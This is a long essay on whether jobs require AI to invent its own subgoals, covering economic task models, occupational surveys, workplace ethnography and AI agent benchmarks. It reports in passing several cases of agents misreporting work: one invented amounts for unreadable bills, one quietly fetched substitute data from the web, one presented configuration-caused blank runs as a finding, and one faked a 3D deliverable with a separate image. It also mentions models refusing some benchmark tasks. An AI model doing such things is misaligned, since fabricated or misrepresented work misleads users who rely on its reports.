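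They also studied where the new titles came from, using patent texts to separate inventions that automate an occupation's work from inventions that add to what it can produce. New titles appeared more often in occupations with many inventions of the second kind and in those where demand for the work was rising, while automation slowed the appearance of new titles.

The 60 per cent figure is strong evidence that no task list written in 1940 would have been adequate for 2018, but weaker evidence that paid work requires AI that sets its own subgoals. A new job title can mean that the work itself is new, as with maintaining wind turbines, or that enough people now specialise in something others used to do alongside their main work. Secretaries, for example, booked hotels and drew up guest lists before there were conference planners. Nor does a new title show how much planning the job requires,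 since a technician may maintain wind turbines from a checklist. Someone who holds the fixed-list view can therefore accept the finding and reply that developers only need to add task families as fast as the economy does, which has not been very fast over eight decades.

Work may be changing faster now. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways, and that the mix of work in AI-related postings had broadened. This is direct but limited support for the recombination view. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the study's finding that, among postings in the same line of work and the same month, those related to AI had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher but hourly rates only 1.5 per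 cent higher. Hourly contracts related to AI involved about 41 per cent more hours in their first 90 days.

These are correlations, and the budgets and the hours come from different sets of contracts. Still, clients who needed a rare new ability would probably have to offer a noticeably higher rate, so a longer job at almost the usual rate looks more like a larger set of familiar tasks.

People are also taking on tasks from each other's occupations. In another report in the series, OpenAI found that 43.5 per cent of the occupation-specific work messages people sent to ChatGPT concerned tasks that historically belonged to a different occupation. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that some of these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI, so a job may broaden while its title stays the same. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* concludes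 that the task list is changing. That is true of each job's list, but the 43.5 per cent counts only tasks that some occupation already had. A study that sorts messages into known tasks cannot find tasks that no occupation's list includes.

### A model in which new tasks keep coming

Economists who forecast wages don't yet have this evidence, so they assume an answer in their models. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) assume that the economy never runs out of new tasks. They order tasks from simple and old to complex and new, and at any moment the economy uses only those from N − 1 to N. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest.

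Two things can happen. Automation moves I up and takes tasks away from people. The invention of new tasks moves N up, gives people something new to do, and retires the oldest task at the bottom. In the simplest version, in which spending divides evenly over the tasks and firms use machines wherever they can, the wage is

W = (N − I) × Y / L,

where Y is total output and L the number of workers. Labour's share of income is just N − I, the length of the stretch that people still do.

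Suppose this share is 0.60 and machines take over another 0.05. Labour's share falls to 0.55, and the wage falls too unless output per worker rises by more than 9 per cent. If new tasks then raise N by 0.05, the share returns to 0.60. Wages can grow indefinitely with output if N keeps pace with I. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that it may, because automation makes labour cheaper, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks for people more profitable.

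The hopeful result depends on an assumption that people are relatively better than machines at newer tasks. That was reasonable for machines that needed a programmer to study the task first. If an AI could learn a new task as quickly as a person could, the limit of automation (I) would rise with the newest task (N) and then catch up with it, and labour's share of income would shrink towards nothing even as new tasks kept appearing. An endless supply of new work therefore protects wages only if machines are slow to learn it. The model also leaves out subgoals, because it assumes that each new task arrives ready-made and that people never have to work out how to do it.

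### A model with a finite list

Restrepo later took the opposite starting point. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. He writes Ω for the set of all valuable work and calls it a large discrete set. Restrepo's July 2025 draft says outright that he assumes it to be finite. The amount of any type of work ω that the economy gets done is

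X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω),

where L is human labour, Q is computing power, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour. For work that no machine can do, α is infinite. Restrepo's premise is that α eventually becomes finite for everything in Ω, and that total computing power grows without limit.

He divides Ω into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, and as it grows, either the amount of this work must keep increasing or its value must rise without limit. He suggests that examples might include producing energy, logistics and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount and a bounded price while the economy grows. He suggests that this might include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of academic economists.

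All bottleneck work is eventually automated. If only people did some of it, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would become worthwhile to use computers for it too. People may keep doing bottleneck work alongside computers, but the economy no longer depends on their work. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, because there are already more than enough people to do it and computing power is more useful elsewhere.

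The wage of someone with skill s then settles at

W(s) = A × CEU(s),

where A is the value of one unit of computing power. CEU(s), the "compute-equivalent units" of the skill, is the largest α among the types of work that people with this skill can do. If it took 10 units of computing power to replace an hour of the accountant's ordinary closing work and 500 to replace an hour of tracing strange credits, the accountant would trace credits and earn the value of 500 units. People who do supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this formula gives, since otherwise it would pay to automate them.

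Wages stop growing at that level while output grows with computing power, so labour's share of income goes to zero. This result applies to a distant limit. At Restrepo's highest estimate for the human brain, 10^18 operations per second, eight billion people have about eight million times the capacity he gives for all of today's computers. He estimates that computers might reach 10^54 operations per second in the long run, and eight billion brains would have less than one part in 10^26 of that capacity.

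The transition depends on whether computing power or know-how is scarce. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate a skill's easiest tasks first, workers move gradually to the harder ones, and total wages rise throughout. If know-how is the constraint, changes come in jumps. As long as one necessary task can't be automated, the people who can do it earn a premium because they are scarce. Once someone finds a way to automate that task, their wage drops at once. An accountant whose income depends on the twelfth month would be in this position.

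Restrepo's model doesn't depend much on the list being finite. Restrepo never asks whether a type of work is a task family with one procedure behind it, so "Deal with whatever comes up" could be an element of Ω with a very large α without changing any equation. Wages have a ceiling because some task is the most expensive to automate. A finite list always has such a task. An infinite list may have one too, and the draft notes that infinitely many tiny tasks would give similar results with more technical trouble. But if the tasks on an infinite list became more expensive to automate without limit, there would be no largest α and no ceiling.

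### A model that allows both answers

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, turn exactly this point into the variable of interest. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines do every task up to a level that rises over time. Write Φ for the share of tasks below that level, K for capital, which here means the machines, and σ for how easily one task can stand in for another. Leaving aside general growth in productivity, the wage is

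w = ((1 − Φ) × Y / L)^(1/σ)

for as long as labour is scarcer in the tasks that only people can do than machines are in the automated ones. After that, people and machines are interchangeable at the margin and the wage is simply 1.

An example shows how wages depend on the race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose σ = ½, with one unit of labour and four units of capital. With half the tasks automated, output is 3.2 and the wage is 2.56. If automation reaches three quarters of the tasks and capital stays the same, output rises to 4.9 but the wage falls to 1.5, because the same workers crowd into fewer tasks. If capital instead triples to 12, the wage rises to 5.2, because machines are now plentiful and the remaining human tasks limit output. Once machines can do every task, with capital still at 12, output is 13 and the wage is 1.

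If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If they don't, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of tasks falls as complexity rises. When it falls slowly (a thick tail), each advance in automation removes only a modest part of the remaining work, so capital has time to accumulate and wages can rise forever. When it falls quickly (a thin tail), automation proceeds faster than capital accumulates, and wages can fall to the same low level even though machines still can't do some tasks.

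The collapse is compatible with Restrepo's proof that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares the final state with an economy that has no computing power. In the example, one unit of labour without any machines would also earn a wage of 1, so the collapse returns wages to that level from the higher one they reached while the machines still required labour. His proof is that a group of workers could always withdraw and produce as people did before, which fails if they would need land or energy that producers using AGI are also bidding for.

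The bounded and unbounded scenarios don't necessarily match the fixed-list and open-ended views, because a task can be more complex without being novel. An endless tail of ever more complex tasks could consist entirely of longer plans built from *Correct*, *Query* and *Split*. A machine that knew these three methods could then handle more complex tasks as its computing power grew, without ever needing a subgoal that the manual didn't supply.

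## How often do workers have to set their own subgoals?

In the large surveys of working life, workers report how much freedom their job allows and how often they have to stop and think, but not how often they have to set their own subgoals. Researchers have to infer that from the survey answers or watch people work.

### Who decides what to do next?

One question in the O*NET survey comes close to measuring this. Workers report how much of their job someone else has laid out in advance, and how far they can "determine tasks, priorities, and goals" for themselves. According to O*NET's *General and Operations Managers*, 73 per cent of these managers answered "a lot of freedom" and another 25 per cent "some freedom". For customer service representatives, O*NET reports that 31 per cent answered "limited freedom" to what appears to be the same question under a newer name.

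The difference is in the expected direction, but the question combines several things. For example, an accountant can set priorities every morning by choosing whether to start with the bank or the suppliers, without inventing a subgoal.

O*NET also asks, "How much decision making freedom, without supervision, does the job offer?" Singulariki's *Freedom to Make Decisions* lists the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

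| Occupation | Rating |
|---|---|
| Press machine operators, metal and plastic | 2.36 |
| Nuclear power reactor operators | 3.03 |
| Customer service representatives | 3.05 |
| General and operations managers | about 4.8 |
| Carpet installers | 4.87 |
| Chief executives | 4.95 |
| Motorboat operators | 4.96 |

(The managers' figure is a calculation from their answers, which were 86 per cent "a lot of freedom" and 11 per cent "some freedom".)

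Motorboat operators have very slightly more freedom than chief executives on this scale, and carpet installers have nearly as much. A carpet installer working alone makes every decision without a supervisor, but has probably made most of those decisions hundreds of times before. Reactor operators have about as little freedom as call-centre staff, presumably because improvising in a control room is dangerous and the procedures have been worked out in advance. The ratings therefore reflect supervision much more than how often the work calls for a new plan. The average over all 894 rated occupations is 4.09, so a high score doesn't distinguish the jobs that require new plans.

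How closely supervisors watch the work is a better guide for data entry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) reports that in 2023 a supervisor reviewed the work of 52.2 per cent of data entry keyers more than once a day, compared with 33.3 per cent of all workers, though the figure for keyers has a standard error of almost 10 points. A supervisor was present for 98.2 per cent of the keyers. Machinery or software controlled the workload of 61.2 per cent of people who run packaging and filling machines, and the Bureau says that technology or the supervisor makes many of the decisions in such jobs.

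Somebody else still has to make those decisions, just as somebody else has to deal with the strange discrepancy a bookkeeping clerk passes on. If an AI took over only the keying, the supervisor would still have to make them.

### Five minutes of thought

In the same survey, the Bureau asks employers, instead of workers, how often a worker is responsible for problems that take "more than 5 minutes to think of a good solution" (Cluskey and Monaco, 2021, *Minds at work*). The five minutes don't include time spent getting the answer from someone else or working through a standard protocol. This makes the question unusually useful here, because an accountant who is following the office manual doesn't count as solving a problem, however long the work takes.

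In the preliminary figures for 2020, 76.4 per cent of lawyers had to solve such problems more than once a day, as did 65.0 per cent of nurse practitioners, 47.1 per cent of people in architecture and engineering, and 8.0 per cent of those in construction and extraction. Among nursing assistants, 90.7 per cent of jobs required it less than once a month or never. *Software Developers, Lawyers, and 11 Other Occupations That Demand Frequent Problem-Solving*, an article by the software company ClickUp, reports from the Bureau's 2022 data that about 14 per cent of all civilian workers had to solve problems daily.

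These numbers support the fixed-list view, since they imply that most people can do their work on most days with what they already know. Data on customer service point the same way. O*NET reports that 68 per cent of representatives make decisions every day that affect other people or the firm's money or reputation, yet Cluskey and Monaco found that 77.6 per cent of these jobs called for five minutes' thought less than once a month, so many of the daily decisions must be quick.

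But another 14.0 per cent of customer service jobs required such problem-solving at least once a day. The United States had 2,814,000 customer service representatives in 2024, so if the 2020 share still held, about 390,000 of them faced such problems daily. O*NET describes the occupation as giving "basic or scripted information". An agent trained on that description would be prepared for most of these jobs but poorly prepared for the rest.

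Whether a problem meets the five-minute rule depends on the worker's experience as well as on the problem. An accountant who has never seen a credit without paperwork may think about it for half an hour. After the twentieth, the same accountant looks for a rebate clause straight away, and the employer accurately reports fewer problems even though the credits are just as unusual. Some of the low figures may therefore reflect experience that an AI would first have to acquire. The rule can also count problems that require no new subgoal, such as when someone spends five minutes choosing between two familiar ways of booking a cost.

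The Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to replace the question with one about complexity. It asked employers to rate the hardest problems in a job as low, moderate or high, based partly on how unusual the solutions were. This would have come closer to what the three views disagree about. But in 90 trial interviews, a significant number of respondents didn't understand the question, and they tended to describe the typical problem instead of the hardest one. The most frequent answer was "moderate". The Bureau dropped the question before the final field test, along with another on how often workers change tasks. So employers can report roughly how often a worker has to stop and think, but they struggle to rate how unusual the solutions are.

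The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers several dozen countries, asks workers directly. It defines a problem in almost the same way, as a new or difficult situation in which one has to think for a while about what to do next, but it has a higher threshold for complex problems. These must take at least 30 minutes to find a good solution for, not counting the time needed to carry it out, so most quick choices are excluded. An accountant who thinks for that long about a credit has probably broken the problem into parts, but the answer still wouldn't show whether the parts were new or remembered from an earlier case.

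The economist David Deming found in *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (2021) that American employment had shifted towards occupations that require a lot of decision-making. Workers in these jobs keep improving for longer, and their pay keeps rising for longer too. Deming links the shift to a change in earnings between 1960 and 2017, when earnings growth over a working life more than doubled and the age at which earnings peak rose from the late thirties to the mid-fifties.

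Deming's explanation fits the view that AI only needs to master a finite set of task types at least as well as it fits the common interpretation that work is becoming more open-ended. In his model, workers have to predict how an action will turn out in a particular situation, and older workers have an advantage because they can draw on similar decisions they have made before. An AI trained on many cases might acquire the same advantage without becoming any better at setting its own goals, provided that new cases resemble old ones closely enough.

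### What the manual leaves out

Anthropologists, some of them Xerox employees, began describing what people do at work in the 1980s. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* complained that nobody in AI had bothered to do so.

For *Office Procedures as Practical Action* (1983), Lucy Suchman watched staff in an accounting office try to sort out an overdue bill when part of the paperwork was missing. The official procedure ran from order to delivery to invoice to payment. The staff had to work out what must have happened from the paperwork that remained, then produce a file that looked as though the procedure had run normally. Suchman concluded that the smooth flow of a procedure is a result office workers aim for, and that their actual work is producing it.

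This case is almost exactly like the odd month, and it is evidence against the view that a written procedure captures the job. The staff set subgoals, since they had to decide which missing fact to establish next. But they established each fact with ordinary office skills, such as checking a record or asking a colleague, so the case fits the recombination view better than the open-ended one.

Suchman's better-known book, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), argued more broadly that plans guide what people do without determining it. In her example, a canoeist may plan a route through rapids carefully from above, but falls back on practised skill once in the water. AI researchers have often read the book as an argument against planning programs, and it is a good argument against those that plan everything in advance. But the example doesn't show that the canoeist needs new subgoals on the way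 down. Skilled reactions handle most of what the plan left open, and an agent might learn these from practice, as it learns anything else.

Julian Orr, also at Xerox, followed the technicians who repaired its photocopiers. The company gave them manuals with step-by-step diagnostic procedures, but *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes how these often didn't help. Instead, the technicians relied on stories they told each other, over lunch or beside a broken machine, about strange faults and how somebody had fixed them. In one case, a technician and a specialist spent hours on a machine with misleading error codes, running tests and swapping stories about similar faults until they had an explanation that fitted.

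Most of the technicians' stories describe known tricks that haven't reached the manual. Xerox later built a database called Eureka where technicians could share such tips, so much of the missing knowledge could be written down. The machine with the misleading codes is harder to classify, because no single story contained the diagnosis and the two men had to draw on several to decide what to test next. They were searching for the diagnosis, and they used the many cases they remembered to decide where to look.

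Trade unions expose the gap between written rules and what a job takes when they work to rule. Staff do everything the rules require and nothing else, and the service slows down or stops. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers would protest by obeying the whole traffic code, which brought traffic to a halt.

Work-to-rule is strong evidence that the rulebook doesn't describe what an AI would have to learn, but weak evidence that workers invent subgoals. On a normal day, Paris taxi drivers keep traffic moving by bending the traffic code in ways they all know, and an AI trained on recordings of real driving would learn these habits without needing to plan. The protesters also choose the most obstructive reading of each rule, so the chaos makes the rules look less complete than they are.

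### People and agents on the same job

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave the same 16 work assignments to people and AI agents, so the subgoals of the two groups can be compared. For each assignment they hired three people with relevant professional experience, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, mouse clicks and key presses. The four agent set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different language models. The assignments drew on five skills, such as data analysis and design, which are involved in 71.9 per cent of the tasks O*NET lists for 287 computer-using occupations.

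Wang and colleagues first turned a person's thousand clicks and an agent's thirty-odd actions into lists of steps, so that the two could be compared. A program cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that belonged together and labelled each step with its purpose, so that adjusting column widths and adding borders became "apply formatting to data sheet". By their definition, each step achieves "a distinguishable sub-goal". A language model then matched one worker's steps with another's, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

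People and agents shared 83.0 per cent of their broad steps, and 99.8 per cent of the matched steps came in the same order. People who worked without AI matched one another on 84.0 per cent. The detailed steps were much less similar. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used ordinary applications. Agents matched 34.9 per cent of the detailed steps of people who also wrote programs, and 7.1 per cent of the detailed steps of those who didn't.

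So on assignments like these, the broad subgoals are quite predictable, while the choice of means varies much more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write the subgoals down, but it doesn't show how the workers arrived at them, because many steps could hardly come in another order. Workers have to open the file before they can chart the data, for example, so someone planning from first principles would reach the same sequence as someone following a checklist. The assignments also came with instructions and the necessary files, which prevented many of the problems that arose in Suchman's accounting office.

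The 83.0 per cent is probably too high as well. Wang and colleagues report that the labels often repeated the instruction even when the agent had done something else. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. The label for such a step might still say that the agent had extracted the data, in which case the step would count as shared.

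Agents finished much faster, taking 88.3 per cent less time on assignments that both they and people completed successfully, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower. Newer models have left those success rates behind. The attempts to repair the failures are still informative, because they separate a missing subgoal from a missing skill:

- *The scanned bills.* Wang and colleagues gave the agent the steps a person had followed, which were to view the bills one at a time, take the data from each, and combine the results at the end. The agent then did the job correctly.
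- *The data analysis.* Manus got stuck looking through folders for the right files, and a person's list of steps didn't help. When a person fetched the files, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7 per cent less time than it took a person alone.

The agent with the bills evidently had the necessary skills but lacked a good order for using them. A written procedure can fill that kind of gap. Manus probably had the right order already but couldn't carry out one of the steps. A benchmark would count both as failures, but only the first involves setting subgoals.

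Another agent did set its own subgoal. A user had given it some companies' annual reports as PDFs, and when it had trouble extracting the numbers, it searched the web for the companies' reports instead. Because such reports are public, this may have done no harm beyond the risk of picking up the wrong figures, but it would have been useless with a client's private accounts. The agent got around an obstacle nobody had planned for, as workers must do according to the open-ended view, but its user would have preferred to be told that it couldn't read the files.

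People also changed their steps when they used AI. Those who gave it a single step kept most of their usual workflow, with a 76.8 per cent match to people working unaided. The match fell to 40.3 per cent for those who gave it the whole assignment, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging what the AI had made. A list of steps recorded in an office without AI would miss much of this work, although checking someone else's draft is not a new kind of activity.

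The people sometimes did more than the assignment asked. Two of the three who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, and none of the agents did. Employers usually want this, so an experienced designer does it without being told.

### The deadline Anna didn't ask about

Unrequested work of this kind can matter much more than the layout of a web page. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, built a test around it called *DAYJOB* (2026). The test contains 50 simulated tax assignments with a median of 30 files each, and the leading model passed only 10.8 per cent of its attempts. In one assignment, a client called Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether closing its sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

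American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if, among other conditions, they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Suppose that Anna had lived there for several years before she left. The calculation then goes like this:

1. For a sale in October 2026, the five years begin in October 2021. She lived there for nearly three of them, so she qualifies.
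2. For a sale in January 2027, they begin in January 2022. She lived there for about two years and seven months of that period, and still qualifies.
3. For a sale at the end of August 2027, they begin at the end of August 2022. She has exactly two years left, and after that she has too few.

Anna's question requires only the first two steps. The agent running on OpenAI's Astra got them right and told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement. In five attempts it never mentioned that the exclusion would run out at the end of August 2027, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned this all five times.

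House sales sometimes fall through. If Anna's buyer withdrew in January and the next one took until September, she could face a large tax bill that she had no reason to expect, even though the answer to her question was correct. To foresee this, an adviser has to consider what Anna wants, which is to sell without losing the tax break, and then work out how late she can sell and still keep it. Finding that deadline is a subgoal that serves Anna's purpose, though she didn't ask for it. So far the case supports the open-ended view.

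A tax partner training a junior would instead treat this as a single line on a checklist: "When a client asks about the timing of a home sale, tell them when the exclusion runs out." A broader line, "if a tax break has a time limit, say when it ends", would cover many other clients. Astra had all the arithmetic it needed. With such a line in its instructions, it would very likely have found the deadline, and a developer could train the habit into it with a few hundred practice cases. Surge sells material for such training, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need it, and it chose this case to open its announcement.

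Opus may have succeeded all five times because it worked out what Anna's plans depended on, or because it learned from its training that advice on this exclusion usually comes with a date. Testers could find out more by changing the case so that the danger came from something advisers rarely mention, such as an unusual clause in the contract of sale. A model would have a fair chance of finding the clause if it reasoned from Anna's purpose, but would miss it if it relied only on the pattern from its training.

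In another of Surge's assignments, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Opus told them that they weren't legally married and should keep the accounts separate, which Surge describes as a plan built on an unverified assumption. The advice depended on whether the couple were married, much as Anna's tax break depended on the date, but this time Opus didn't make checking that fact a goal. One slip is weak evidence, but it fits a model that has learned many particular checks slightly better than one that always checks for anything that could defeat the client's purpose.

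## How evenly do AI agents perform across occupations?

Researchers have tested AI agents far more on programming than on any other kind of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks with the American labour market. They used a language model to match a sample of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to the job families and work activities in O*NET. Together, the benchmarks covered 85.4 per cent of the activities but only 56.5 per cent of the job families.

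### What the tests cover

Those percentages correspond to 35 of 41 activities and 13 of 23 job families. The activities are the finest level of detail in Wang and colleagues' list, but they are still as broad as "Making Decisions and Solving Problems". High coverage of activities is easy to reach because an activity counts as covered if a single task matches it, and one task can count towards several activities. For example, a task that requires an agent to read a supplier's email, update the ledger and write back might cover four or five.

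Benchmarks seem to exercise nearly every skill already and lack only some of the settings, which a supporter of the recombination view might take as good news. But the count doesn't show that an agent able to gather information for a programmer can also gather it for a nurse. It also doesn't show that agents fail in the other ten job families, since none of the sampled tasks matched those families. Wang and colleagues kept manual work in their list, and tests of computer work would naturally miss some of it.

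Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks for AI agents, although those occupations employ only 7.6 per cent of American workers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital, yet only 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples come from management and 0.3 per cent from law. Few examples involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

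Wang and colleagues say this is because benchmark builders prefer work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check. Developers have the same reason to train agents on such work. So an agent that is better at programming than at management has probably also had much more practice at programming.

### Six tests of paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 mostly digital occupations, selected for their high total pay from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. The instructions contain the full context, and the model completes the work without asking questions. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compare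 the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients paid for, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

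In 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, by mid-2026. Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 15. Some of the improvement came from a better harness, in which a second agent criticises the work as a demanding client would and the first agent revises it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, so current agents would probably score higher.

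Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed, covering 55 subfields of computer-based work. Programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's output with a hidden reference, which rules out some of the most open-ended work. For example, agents can be asked to reproduce an existing game, but not to "design an RPG game with monsters", because no program can check the result. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has a newer leaderboard with 122 public tasks.

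The other three tests are narrower. APEX-Agents, on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, has tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours and use ordinary office software. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* has 206 tasks in eleven fields. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held them to the same standards as the staff.

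| Test | What the score counts | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work at least as good as an expert's | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | October 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | mid-2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Tasks completed in full | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | late 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor's score for multi-hour tasks | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | late 2026 |
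| GDPx | Score averaged over eleven fields | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 26 November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Marking criteria met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 26 October 2026 |

These scores are hard to compare because they count different things. Epoch AI's score is 65 per cent and the Remote Labor Index's is 15.8, but Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65 per cent. They had also removed a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. The score therefore leaves out the most successful case.

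### The argument for testing only valuable fields

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to try to represent the whole economy by selecting fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. The firm argues that AI's impact is very uneven and will become more so. It says many tasks already aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2, so tests of the best models should focus on where they will matter most. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate, and covers chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI self-improvement, hardware design, materials science, AI alignment and software engineering.

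This is a good argument about how to measure progress at the frontier. It also seems to support the fixed-list view, because if a few fields hold most of the value, developers need far fewer task families to capture it. But several of the eleven fields are kinds of research, so focusing on valuable work may shorten the list and still leave the tasks that are hardest to reduce to a procedure.

The argument applies less well to paid work in general. A task that isn't worth giving to an expensive model may be worth giving to a cheap one, and prices change. For example, an accountant's monthly close is worth automating even if it doesn't need the most capable model.

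GDPx also shows that an agent's scores can vary across fields for reasons other than ability. Kan and colleagues report that safety filters lower the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by blocking some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores best in biology, and they think this is probably because its rivals refuse more often.

### Comparing one field with another

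Comparing scores across tests can be misleading, even for a single model in a single occupation. On the software engineering tests that Snorkel AI lists, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 16.6 per cent for changes to several files, 39.3 per cent for senior-level tasks, 48.9 per cent for designing code libraries and 64.8 per cent for work in a command-line terminal. Since its scores vary this much within programming, the gap between the best score on Snorkel's legal test (46.0 per cent) and the best on its finance test (25.1 per cent) doesn't show that law is easier than finance.

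Scores also vary widely within financial work. The best score on Mercor's accounting test is 61.8 per cent. On MBABench 2.0, another test that Snorkel AI lists, agents build financial models in spreadsheets, and the best agent passes only 15.8 per cent of the tasks.

Comparisons within one test are fairer, because the same people chose the tasks and set the rules. On Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues averaged the partial-credit scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by field. Both models did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, scoring roughly 55 to 85 per cent. Business and law came next, at about 50 to 55 per cent, and education was lowest, at under 25 per cent. The two models have similar strengths and weaknesses, though different companies made them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pattern partly reflects training, which includes much more tool use in fields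 close to programming than in specialised professions.

The ranking is rough, since some fields have few tasks. Version 1.1 has 19 public tasks in business and finance, but only two in law and two in education and information. The experts in each field also chose which tasks to submit, so the education tasks may have been harder.

The causes of failure are more relevant to the dispute about subgoals. Sun and colleagues classified the failed attempts of an agent running on Opus 4.7 and found that in about three quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or chose an unsuitable approach. They conclude that agents lack knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out steps. For example, an agent that doesn't know the profession's usual software often writes an improvised script instead. Training on the right software could fix that, as the fixed-list view predicts. But the agent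 may have chosen some unsuitable approaches because it failed to set the right subgoal, and the classification doesn't separate these cases from those caused by missing knowledge.

The Remote Labor Index compares each AI's work with that of a professional who did the same project, so it controls for difficulty better than most tests. In the 2025 results, agents succeeded mainly at creative audio and image work, writing, and collecting data from the web. They could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment, design a logo or program an interactive chart. Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the AI submissions and missing or malformed parts in 35.7 per cent. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a set of pictures in which a house changed its appearance from one view to the next.

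Many of these agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game. This missing skill can also hide a missing subgoal, because an agent that can't see a fault has no reason to make repairing it its next goal. In the mid-2026 results, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic pictures of it. The Center for AI Safety found that the 3D model was crude and untextured, and that GPT-5.5 had made the attractive picture separately with an image generator. A client would notice this only by opening the 3D file.

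### Clear and unclear instructions

Hong and colleagues found that AI agents were generally better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher who saw so many blanks would check the set-up first. The agent didn't set that subgoal, but it could easily be a line on a checklist, like the deadline for Anna's house sale.

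METR, which evaluates AI models, found a similar difference in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer. But when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

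XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) comes closest to the accountant's odd month. Its 108 computer tasks include facts the agent must find in old records, emails that change the task halfway through, and conflicts that only a simulated user can settle. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on the older version of the test, which has short, self-contained tasks, but completed 20.6 per cent of the new one. Agents were good at individual actions, but they lost track of constraints, missed new information, and guessed when they should have asked. Snorkel AI now lists a score of 44.3 per cent for Opus 5, so agents are improving quickly at this kind of work too.

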